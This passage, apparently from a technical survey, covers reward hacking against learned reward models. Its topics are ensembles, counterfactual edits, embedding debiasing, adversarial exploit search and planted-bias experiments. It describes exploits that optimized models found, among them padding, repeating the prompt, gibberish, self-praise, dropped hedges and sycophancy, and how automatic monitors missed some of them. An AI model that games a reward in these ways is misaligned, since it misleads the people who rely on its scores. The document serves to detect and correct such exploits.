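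Coste and colleagues trained all five models on identical data and varied only the random seed, so differences between the models show only the effect of the seed. A chance cue in the labels could have misled all five. They decided against splitting the data because models trained on less of it perform worse. That is a reasonable concern for neural networks, but the loss in performance depends on the method. With the averaging estimator, the mean of five scorers trained on separate fifths of the labels is exactly the scorer trained on all of them, so the disagreement between the five can be measured without making the combined scorer worse.

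Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human labels. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and model size. One task used about 22,000 human comparisons of a chatbot's answers, and another used human comparisons of Reddit summaries.

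The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons for these two tasks, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose differently more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, and overrated each other's choices. So changing only the seed of the final training stage underestimates how uncertain a reward is.

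Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining. On the Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting generator 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when the ensemble's members had different pretraining. Averaging the members' scores was usually as good as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

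### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five habits that their ensembles did not prevent. In the chatbot comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the share rose to roughly 50%, as it did with three of the five members used alone. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

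The lists are puzzling because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The reward models must have extrapolated similarly from something else in the data or from their pretraining. All the models in the ensemble also learned from the same preference labels, so the experiment can't show which of these habits a model trained on separate labels would have exposed.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit with a simple model. Let the error of scorer $j$ on an output be $c + u_j$, where all $J$ scorers share $c$ and the $u_j$ are independent. The variance of the average score's error, and the expected disagreement $D$ (the variance of the scores around their average), are

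$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

Adding scorers reduces only the second term of the error, and the disagreement between scorers doesn't depend on $c$. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can identify the shared error. If every scorer adds a point for greenness, the scores are the same as if green pictures really were a point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information about the target.

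That information is hard to obtain in the quantities needed. Afrin and Shihab devised a statistical guarantee on how far selection can go wrong and tested it on school maths problems, where the target can be measured by checking for the exact answer. With 80 pairs of answers the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. On 120 test problems, an ensemble of five existing reward models selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat taking the mean. The model that generated the answers got only 3% of them right, so these results may not carry over to stronger generators.

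Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual combination rules are versions of one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{-r_j/\beta}\right).$$

The formula approaches the mean of the scores when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when it is very small. If eight of ten scorers give an output 1 and two give it −1, the mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1 and the formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 0.18. For normally distributed scores, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, but the variance is hard to estimate from a small ensemble. The estimate's relative error is about 71% with five independent members and 141% with only two, a reward and a single control scorer. Agreement between two scorers on a single image is therefore weak evidence, and averaging the gap between their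 scores over many images is safer.

Other recent work examines what the members share. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members that each adjusted some weights throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than separate scoring heads on a shared network. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a model that predicts a robot's movements with five heads on one shared network. Replacing this model with five independently trained ones doubled the agreement between the spread of predictions and their actual error. The test used only four recorded movements, and the independent models had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so greater capacity may explain part of the gain.

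With a few hundred labels, the usual design is a scoring head on a fixed embedding, so every head has the same blind spots. If the embedding barely represents the number of fingers on a hand, heads trained on separate halves of the labels can give a six-fingered hand the same wrong score. Training a control scorer on a different pretrained embedding is an easy way to look for such errors and needs no extra labels. The control would still learn any cue confounded with the target in the images the evaluator marked.

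Larger panels don't necessarily provide more independent information. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding that nine leading language-model judges together provide only about two votes' worth. The paper's own method counts contradictions that several models share, which gives a lower bound on their shared error without any labels. It cannot detect shared errors that are internally consistent, such as a fixed bonus for greenness in every picture.

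## Editing the cue and measuring the change in score

Evaluators can often expose an error that several scorers share, because they know of changes that shouldn't affect the score. If the target is mountains seen from inside a train, it may not matter whether the slopes are green or snowy. A researcher can repaint the slopes in an existing picture, keep everything else as nearly the same as possible, and score both versions. This *counterfactual edit* carries out the intervention that defines a spurious cue.

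The test suits small feedback sets because the reward model does the scoring. A researcher with 300 labels can edit and score 5,000 images without collecting another label. The evaluator only has to check a sample of the edits to confirm that they don't matter. If the change matters in none of 50 edited pairs, then with 95% confidence it matters in fewer than 6% of such edits. As before, asking the evaluator directly whether the change should count is better than relying on another half-second mark.

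Suppose the researcher makes the slopes greener in 50 images from 50 different noise seeds, and the score rises in 40 of them. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability of at least 40 rises would be

$$2^{-50}\sum_{k=40}^{50}\binom{50}{k} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-5},$$

or roughly 1 in 100,000. The reward almost certainly responds to something in the edit.

A linear scoring head will often give an even more lopsided count. If the edit moves every embedding by about the same vector $\Delta$, every score changes by about $\theta \cdot \Delta$, so nearly all of them rise if $\theta \cdot \Delta$ is positive, even when it is tiny. The size of the change is therefore more useful than the count. It can be compared with the effect of an edit that should matter, such as deleting the window frame. If making the slopes greener raises the score enough to offset the missing window, the cue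 is a serious problem.

The same edit can also be scored by models trained on shuffled labels, to show how large a change chance alone produces. In the averaging model with 300 labels, an irrelevant feature gets a weight with a standard deviation of 0.058, so an edit that moves the feature by two standard deviations typically changes the score by about 0.12. With 30 features and a signal strength of 0.5, that is a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. A change of 0.5 would be too large to be due to chance, so it would have to come from a confounded cue, evaluator bias or a genuine preference.

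### Edits that change more than the cue

Editing tools rarely change only one thing. A program that repaints the slopes may also sharpen the picture, and the score may rise because of the sharpening. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction for this in text, where a language model does the editing. The method edits each answer twice and compares the two edited versions, ignoring the original.

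Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be the rewrite of answer $y$ that gives an attribute the value $w$, where 1 means present and 0 absent. For an answer that has the attribute, the obvious estimate of its effect is $r(y) - r(\text{Re}(y,0))$. The double-rewrite estimate is

$$\delta = r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

If the language model tidies up everything it touches, both terms now contain tidied text, and the effect of tidying cancels out.

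To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute with a known effect. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score, and added typos only to reviews that started with one. GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, corrected typos without being asked. One review scored −7.6, its rewrite −5.6, and the rewrite of the rewrite −5.6 again. Comparing the first two scores (the single-rewrite estimate) would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the last two (the double-rewrite estimate) gives an effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average scores both moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

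The proof that the method works assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction, and that they change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. If only the second assumption holds, the estimate is off by the difference between the average side effects in the two directions. For example, an image editor that sharpens every picture would cause no error, but one that adds snow to the window frame as well as the slopes, then clears the frame when changing the scene back to summer, would cause an error that a second edit can't remove. Researchers still have to judge whether an edit changed the intended attribute, and only what they meant by it.

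Comparing averages on real reward models gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so a few hundred would cost about a dollar.

Side effects can also spoil edits to features that should affect the score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) creates training pairs by changing one relevant attribute of an answer, and notes that this can change spurious attributes too. It therefore adds pairs labelled as ties, including pairs in which both answers address an unrelated question, so that the reward model learns not to reward bullet points when the content is irrelevant.

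### Long answers and hedged answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used edited answers to test five public reward models. One was an older model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa. The other four, three from the Skywork series and one from the research institute AllenAI, were near the top of a public leaderboard.

The length test used school maths problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the same model lengthen the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the answers. The first two columns of figures show how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column shows the result for verbose solutions after a correction to the embedding.

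| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model favoured length so strongly that it looked competent whenever the correct solution was the longer one. All four newer models favoured shorter solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. The researchers allow a reward to depend on length as long as padding doesn't make it score a wrong answer above a correct one, which seems a reasonable target. Each verbose solution was a single rewrite by a language model, though, so some of the drop may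 come from other changes in the rewrite.

A correlation between reward and answer length can misleadingly suggest that a model prefers long answers. On a general benchmark, the AllenAI model's rewards had a correlation of +0.37 with answer length, but lengthening correct maths solutions cut the model's accuracy by 25 points. The model may reward length on some questions and penalize it on others, or better answers may be longer in the benchmark.

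To test the effect of hedging, the researchers compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four sets of questions. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Most models also scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same answer with a hedge. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-Llama scored the hedged version higher only 0.7% of the time.

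Hedging is relevant to quality, however. Fein and colleagues want a direct correct answer to rank first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. Hedging should therefore lower the score of a correct answer slightly and raise the score of a wrong one. A reward that always penalizes hedging uses a relevant feature but applies it incorrectly to wrong answers.

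### Removing a direction from the embedding

Edited pairs can also be used to correct the reward. Fein and colleagues embed examples with the cue, $h_i^+$, and without it, $h_j^-$, and subtract one average from the other:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\|\bar h^+ - \bar h^-\|}.$$

This difference-of-means direction is a simple *linear probe*, a direction in the embedding that indicates how strongly a feature is present. The researchers then remove that direction from every embedding before it reaches the scoring head:

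$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is a *null-space projection*, which removes the embedding's component along $p$. If the scoring head is linear, the edit multiplies the effect on the score of moving along $p$ by $1-\alpha$. The effect is zero at $\alpha = 1$, and at $\alpha = 1.5$ it has the opposite sign and half its original size.

The probes needed about 500 examples for most question sets. Removing the length direction closed most of the gap between verbose and concise solutions for three of the newer models, but helped Skywork-Llama only slightly. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to about chance, which suggests that its earlier accuracy had come from length. Removing the hedging direction brought the average penalty for a hedge to between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

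The reward models also had a position bias: their accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points after correction. For the smallest Skywork model it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, so the correction reduced position bias less reliably than the other two biases.

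These corrections did little damage elsewhere. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 selection on new maths problems, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct selections rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that rise came from DeBERTa.

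Fein and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that estimates how reward depends on length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On open-ended questions, the earlier method cut the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation was 0.12, slightly higher than the 0.10 before any correction. Best-of-N selection only compares outputs for the same prompt, so a test for a cue should also compare outputs for the same prompt.

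### Agreement with the user and writing style

Some biases persisted after this treatment. To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a suggested answer to the question ("I think the answer is…"). They kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still preferred the answer that agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time.

Removing an "agreement" direction made models give in to wrong suggestions less often in many cases, but it also removed useful agreement. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, AllenAI's model gave in to wrong suggestions 50.0% of the time before the removal and 36.2% after it. On questions it had got wrong by itself, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. On the maths questions, the removal made it give in more often. A classifier trained on the embeddings could barely distinguish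 agreement with a right suggestion from agreement with a wrong one, so no single direction was available to remove only the harmful kind.

Removing the cue's direction from a reward also removes part of the target's direction when the two overlap. Suppose a reward matches the target perfectly, and the cue's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the target's. After the removal, the reward's cosine with the target is $\sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 0.8$. If the cue's cosine with the target were 0.9, the reward's would fall to 0.44. This may happen with brightness when an evaluator prefers pictures with a clear view, if the embedding represents brightness and clear views similarly.

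The other resistant bias was a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured the probability that one language model assigned to each of 4,800 answers, relative to nine other models, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, with values up to 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text to which Qwen2.5-7B assigned relatively high probability.

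The evidence on style is weaker than the rest because nobody edited an answer's style while holding its content fixed. This is the kind of correlation that Reber and colleagues warn about. Good answers may just be more probable according to a better language model. The researchers also report no attempt to correct rewards by removing a style direction. They did find that a classifier could hardly detect style after they removed one direction from the embeddings, much as with length, so style may be easier to correct than they suggest.

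### Hiding part of the input

A cruder edit deletes part of the input. If the deleted part was essential to the task but the score hardly changes, the reward must depend on other information. Li and colleagues ran this test by hiding the images in POVID and two other datasets.

| Dataset | Image present | Image hidden in testing only | Image hidden in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 82.5% | 85.4% |
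| POVID | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 84.3% | 85.5% |

The last two columns differ in when the image is hidden. Hiding it only in testing shows how much a particular reward model depends on it. Hiding it in training as well shows how much of the labelling can be predicted from the text alone. Balancing the test sets for answer length lowered the text-only scores only slightly, so most of the shortcut lay in patterns subtler than length.

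Li and colleagues then used the text-only reward model to divide pairs from other datasets into those it ranked correctly and those it ranked incorrectly. The ordinary model, which saw the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Any two models would show some gap, because they tend to fail on the same difficult or mislabelled pairs, but one this large is hard to explain that way. Giving more weight during training to pairs that were difficult for the text-only model raised accuracy on other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it by 1.2 points on the original ones.

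In a small image project, a researcher can run a similar test by fitting one reward to the full embedding and a second, deliberately crude one to the average red, green and blue in each picture. The colour reward has only three weights, which are easy to estimate from 300 labels. If it predicts held-out labels as well as the full reward does, those labels provide no evidence that the full reward has learned anything beyond colour.

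A small change in score isn't always a sign of a fault in the reward model. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question from a maths problem generally changed the reward less than deleting the steps of the solution. Solutions often restate the problem, so a model could still judge much of the reasoning without the question. A large change can also be misleading, because an input with text deleted may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

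### Measuring sensitivity during training

*DynaCF* repeats the edits while the reward model is still learning. For each training pair, it takes the score gap between winner and loser, $m = r(w) - r(l)$, and computes it again after neutralizing surface features of the winner such as formatting or stock phrases. If $m'_k$ is the gap after the $k$-th of $K$ edits, the pair's sensitivity and weight are

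$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |m - m'_k| + \mu \times (\text{share of edits with } m'_k < 0), \qquad \text{weight} = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

Pairs whose ranking depends heavily on surface features count for less, but none disappears completely.

On HelpSteer3, a large public preference dataset, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The worse answer in these comparisons has the more elaborate style, so the smaller model only went from a harmful bias toward that style to chance accuracy. Computing the sensitivities once before training gave 38.5%, below the uncorrected result, because the reward model had not yet learned the biases that the edits were meant to detect.

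The earlier example of 300 pairs with 15 conflict pairs shows why reweighting could help a small set. Suppose the 285 ordinary pairs all drop to a weight of 0.1. The winners in the 15 conflict pairs have no cue to neutralize, so those pairs keep a weight of 1 and now make up 34% of the total weight instead of 5%. If the weights stayed at these values, the cue's score advantage after very long training would fall from 1.5 to about 0.3. The unequal weights would also add noise, making the 300 labels about as informative as 106 equally weighted ones.

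### Cues that nobody listed

All these tests need someone to name the cue first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the explainer, to propose candidates in plain words. The explainer is given two answers, told which one the reward model scored higher, and suggests behaviours that might account for the difference. A second language model then adds the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if adding the behaviour raises the first answer's score and removing it lowers the other's. The explainer learns to prefer suggestions that pass this test to plausible ones that fail it.

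On one reward model, 48.4% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed the edit test in both directions, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. More than half still failed, so even a fluent explanation of a reward needs to be tested with edits. He and colleagues used just 50 pairs of answers to find six possible biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. These included familiar biases, such as padding and polished language, and some that are easy to overlook, such as repeating details of the user's situation or adding a precise-looking confidence range.

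They then tried to correct the biases by inserting these behaviours into rejected answers and training the reward model further. Accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so less than a third of the improvement depended on the discovered cues.

Inserting cues only into rejected answers also risks creating a new shortcut, as it did in POVID. A reward model trained this way could learn to penalize confidence ranges even where they are useful. The benchmark tests whether the model scores bad answers too high when they contain the cue, so it would not detect a model that now scores good answers with the cue too low. Inserting the cue equally often into preferred and rejected answers would avoid the new correlation.

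### Editing the scoring head

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave the embedding alone and change only the weights of a linear scoring head. For a cue with direction $C$, the new weights are

$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda\,\frac{\theta \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

If $C$ has length 1, this gives the same scores as removing the direction $C$ from the embedding with strength $\lambda$. The methods for choosing the direction, the strength and the cues to correct are new.

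The method first trains an encoder to recognize attributes such as length, formatting, hedging and sycophancy, using both natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites. $C$ is the covariance between the reward model's embedding and the encoder's output for the attribute. $\lambda$ is the value that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs within a set limit. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes without preference labels, by how strongly the reward varies with them and how much each correction would change the scores. It chose the same corrections as with the full dataset in 89% of trials with 100 unlabelled examples, and in 97% with 200.

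Combining several corrections raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and from 67.0% to 73.9% on a benchmark of judging biases. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, was on pairs in which style conflicts with people's preferences. Since chance is 50%, the correction removed the misleading effect of style on these pairs, but the models still identified the better answer little better than chance.

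When Liu and colleagues replaced the covariance with the direction that their network uses to reconstruct the attribute, a single correction gained less than one point on each benchmark, compared with 6 to 16 points with the covariance. The covariance correction also helped in training. A language model wrote 274 words per answer at the start, 331 after training on the original reward, and 285 after training on the corrected one. Another language model rated the shorter answers slightly higher.

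### Corrections from a few hundred labels

These reward models all learned from large preference datasets, generally of tens of thousands of comparisons or more, and Liu and colleagues used 80,000 pairs to learn their corrections. The biases listed for these models may not apply to a scorer fitted to 300 labels. The cues such a scorer picks up by chance depend on which outputs the evaluator happened to mark, so a researcher has to repeat the tests for every new scorer.

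The edits and the linear algebra should carry over to rewards learned from few labels, because neither depends on the number of labels. A small project can estimate a cue's direction from thousands of edited pairs without asking the evaluator to judge each one. The estimate need not be exact, since removing a direction whose cosine with the true one is 0.9 leaves about $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the cue's effect on average.

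Choosing the strength $\alpha$ is harder. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred high-confidence statements for questions the models could answer correctly. With $\alpha = 1$, the correlation between confidence and correctness for the larger Skywork-Qwen model rose from 0.18 to 0.39, but with $\alpha = 1.5$ it fell to 0.01. For Skywork-Llama, even $\alpha = 1$ was too strong and cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

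Tuning the strength on held-out labels would take more labels than a small project has. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which suppresses individual neurons linked to five biases, searched 16,807 combinations of settings on 500 labelled comparisons. A search that wide would badly overfit to only 60 held-out labels. The researcher can instead use edits to choose the strength that brings the average effect of a neutral edit to zero on fresh images, then check that deleting the window frame still lowers the score as much as before.

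Testing many cues also produces false alarms. With 50 edits per cue, 33 changes in the same direction would be significant at the 5% level for a single cue, but about three of 100 harmless cues would reach that threshold. Requiring 38 keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 100 to about 3%. For a linear head, where counts are not very informative, effect sizes need a similar adjustment for the number of cues tested. In the averaging model with 300 labels, a typical chance effect was 0.12, and the largest of 100 would be about 0.3. An effect of that size is real for this scorer, and a generator could exploit it, but it is not evidence that the evaluator is biased.

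### Biases that move elsewhere

A correction can reduce the cue it targets and still make the generator worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against the Skywork-Llama reward, subtracting a penalty for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and fewer were correct on open-ended factual questions. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both changes. The model may have dropped hedges because that was an easy way to shorten its answers.

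Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and prove that a fixed test set can't reliably detect it. A correction that works, one that moves the bias to another cue, and one that goes too far can all give identical results on the same outputs, even if the tester knows each output's true target score. The differences appear only in the outputs the generator produces after optimizing the corrected reward. They examined 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out the two bad outcomes.

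Edits to existing outputs have the same limitation. If a researcher removes greenness from a reward and confirms on 5,000 pictures that it no longer affects the score, a generator optimized against the corrected reward may still produce pictures that score well because of their brightness. Testing brightness too would help, but only if someone had thought of it. Otherwise, Lamparth and colleagues show that detecting the new cue requires outputs from a generator optimized against the corrected reward, with measurements of several cues besides the one the researcher meant to remove.

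## Trial optimization and further labels

A researcher can test how a learned reward behaves under optimization without finishing the real training run. In *trial optimization*, the researcher runs a short, disposable search for outputs that the reward scores highly, and the evaluator labels them. If the outputs are bad, the researcher has found an exploit using only a few dozen labels, which can also help to correct the reward.

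### Best-of-N at rising N

The cheapest trial uses best-of-N selection, since the generator itself stays as it is. For the train-window task, it could work as follows:

1. Generate 10,240 images from separate noise seeds and score them all with the learned reward.
2. For N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, divide the images into groups of N and keep the highest-scoring image from each of 40 groups.
3. At each increase in N, show the evaluator 40 pairs, each with one image picked at the new N and one picked at the previous N. Shuffle the images and hide the scores.
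4. For each N, also record the average learned reward, the average control score and simple measurements such as brightness and greenness.

The four increases take 160 comparisons, or about eleven minutes at four seconds each.

A reasonable rule is to keep increasing N only if the evaluator prefers the new image in at least 24 of the 40 pairs. An increase that made no difference would pass 13% of the time, and one that produced the better image in 70% of pairs would pass about 94%. Waiting for clear evidence of a decline would be riskier. If the evaluator preferred the old images 60% of the time, only about 31% of trials would show a statistically significant majority for them (at least 26 of 40). The target can also dip and then recover, as in some of Khalaf and colleagues' runs, so checking one more value of N before stopping is worthwhile.

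The learned reward also predicts the comparison results. If the new image scores 1 point higher in every pair, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the evaluator will choose it 73% of the time, or in 29 pairs. A result of 20 would be more than three standard errors below that. Some shortfall is normal because selection favours images that the reward happens to overrate.

The simple measurements matter because a cue can drift before it does harm. In the earlier greenness example, best-of-256 selection improves the target considerably, so the evaluator would approve every increase in N. But the selected images would be about 0.55 standard deviations greener than average, a shift of more than three standard errors in a sample of 40 images. Reinforcement learning could push the same cue much further.

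If N = 64 was the last value to pass, a system that uses best-of-N can stop there. For reinforcement learning, the KL divergence of best-of-64 would be too strict a limit. The average learned reward of the images picked at N = 64 is a better one, because Gao and colleagues found the two methods more alike at equal learned reward than at equal KL divergence.

### Searching for exploits on purpose

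Ordinary optimization can miss an exploit because it never happens to produce one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to look for exploits. Their method uses the reward model under test, $R_1$, and a second one, $R_2$. If an answer's $R_1$ score is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the language model receives

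$$R_1(x) - \lambda R_2(x),$$

with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. Otherwise it receives a much lower reward. It therefore learns to write answers that score well on $R_1$ and very badly on $R_2$. Rewarding disagreement alone could also have produced answers that both reward models scored highly, one more than the other.

The researchers tested three large public reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave a higher score to the answer that human annotators considered worse. The annotators judged 50 pairs per method. For comparison, the researchers trained a language model on the ordinary reward for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

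| Reward model | Adversarial search | Ordinary over-optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 18% |

Of the three reward models, one gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. In a similar experiment with simulated labels, the over-optimized answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A researcher who read only those answers would have underestimated how badly the reward could fail.

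The same simulated experiment measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts quality. The correlation between disagreement and the target was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among answers from the adversarial search. Disagreement predicted quality only where the search had made it unusually large.

With 300 labels, the label control from the other half of the data could serve as $R_2$, but it would also score many outputs wrongly. In the averaging model with 30 features and 150 labels per half, the direction that lowers the control score fastest without changing the reward has a cosine of −0.40 with the target. Outputs found this way tend to be worse than average, but many will be fine, so the evaluator has to look at them.

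Bukharin and colleagues skipped that step. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data and trained the reward model again from scratch. Each pair had an above-average ordinary answer as the winner and an adversarial answer as the loser. After two rounds, their search no longer found exploits. Language models trained on the new reward stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training, and it can't find answers that both reward models overrate.

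Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, add an *auditor*, a classifier that estimates from the reward model's embedding whether an answer is genuine or an exploit. The exploit-seeking model gets a higher reward when the auditor mistakes its exploits for genuine answers, and the auditor keeps training on the exploits it missed.

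Their results are a good reason to read the top-scoring outputs. Among answers with a reward above 0.85, exploits outnumbered genuine answers by 74 to 32 in a test of sycophancy, 109 to 10 in a test of length and 303 to 2 in programming tasks. In a balanced sample of such answers, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. GPT-4, given only the text, rated the genuine answers 0.78 on average and the exploits 0.34, and the auditor rated them 0.89 and 0.21.

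### Planted biases

Researchers rarely know which biases a reward has, so it is hard for them to know how long a trial should be. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the biases themselves. Their reward came from a language model judge that scored answers against written criteria and was not fitted to preference labels. A second judge added 0.5 points whenever an answer contained the planted cue. They used the score without this bonus, the *clean reward*, to measure quality.

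They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on two tasks with four cues each. They defined the start of exploitation as the point when the gap between the two rewards and the share of top-scoring answers with the cue had both passed a threshold. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of finding the cue in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. It is above 1 if the cue is more common in successful answers.

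| Task | Planted cue | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
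| Following instructions | Blessing phrases | Never | |
| Medical questions | Fixed format | Never | |

In the six exploited cases, the reward with the bonus kept rising while the clean reward fell or levelled off. A 60-step trial would have revealed no problem in any of the eight cases, and a 200-step trial would have revealed problems in only three. Self-praise, the cue that took longest to appear, was also the most harmful. On a separate test of medical answers, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Self-praise also did the most damage on the instruction task. A short trial that reveals no problem is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimize for longer.

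Wang and colleagues suggest that the generator discovers a cue sooner when the cue tends to accompany success, because training on the task then makes the cue more common too. The table fits this explanation fairly well, but it has only six data points and the odds ratios are unstable. For example, the ratio for the fixed format was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. Wang and colleagues think the two unexploited cues were too rare in their tasks for the generator to find in time, and that it might have exploited them with longer training.

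Best-of-N trials also miss rare behaviour. If one output in 10,000 contains a cue, a group of 256 outputs includes one only 2.5% of the time, however much reward the cue adds. A researcher who already suspects a cue can instruct the model to produce it. When Wang and colleagues did this for their planted cues, the untrained model produced self-praise in 95% of attempts and the fixed format in 66%.

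How evaluators review the outputs also affects which cues they find. Automatic monitors that examined three answers at each of 16 points in training, one point at a time, missed three of the six exploited cues. An automated agent that compared early and late answers and counted their features found all six. Similarly, a person who sees one picture at a time may approve each one, and notice that every slope is the same green only when viewing 40 of them in a grid.

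### Spending labels on conflict pairs

Once a trial has exposed a spurious cue, further labels should go to pairs on which the cue and the target disagree. If they agree on 90% of pairs, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 disagreements. Getting another 30 would take about 300 more labels with random sampling, but only 30 if the pairs are selected for disagreement.

In the earlier calculation for a Bradley-Terry scorer with 270 ordinary pairs, increasing the conflict pairs from 30 to 60 lowers the cue's score advantage after very long training from $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(270/30) \approx 1.10$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(270/60) \approx 0.75$. For two images that meet the target equally well, the predicted chance that the evaluator picks the one with the cue falls from 75% to 68%, when it should be 50%.

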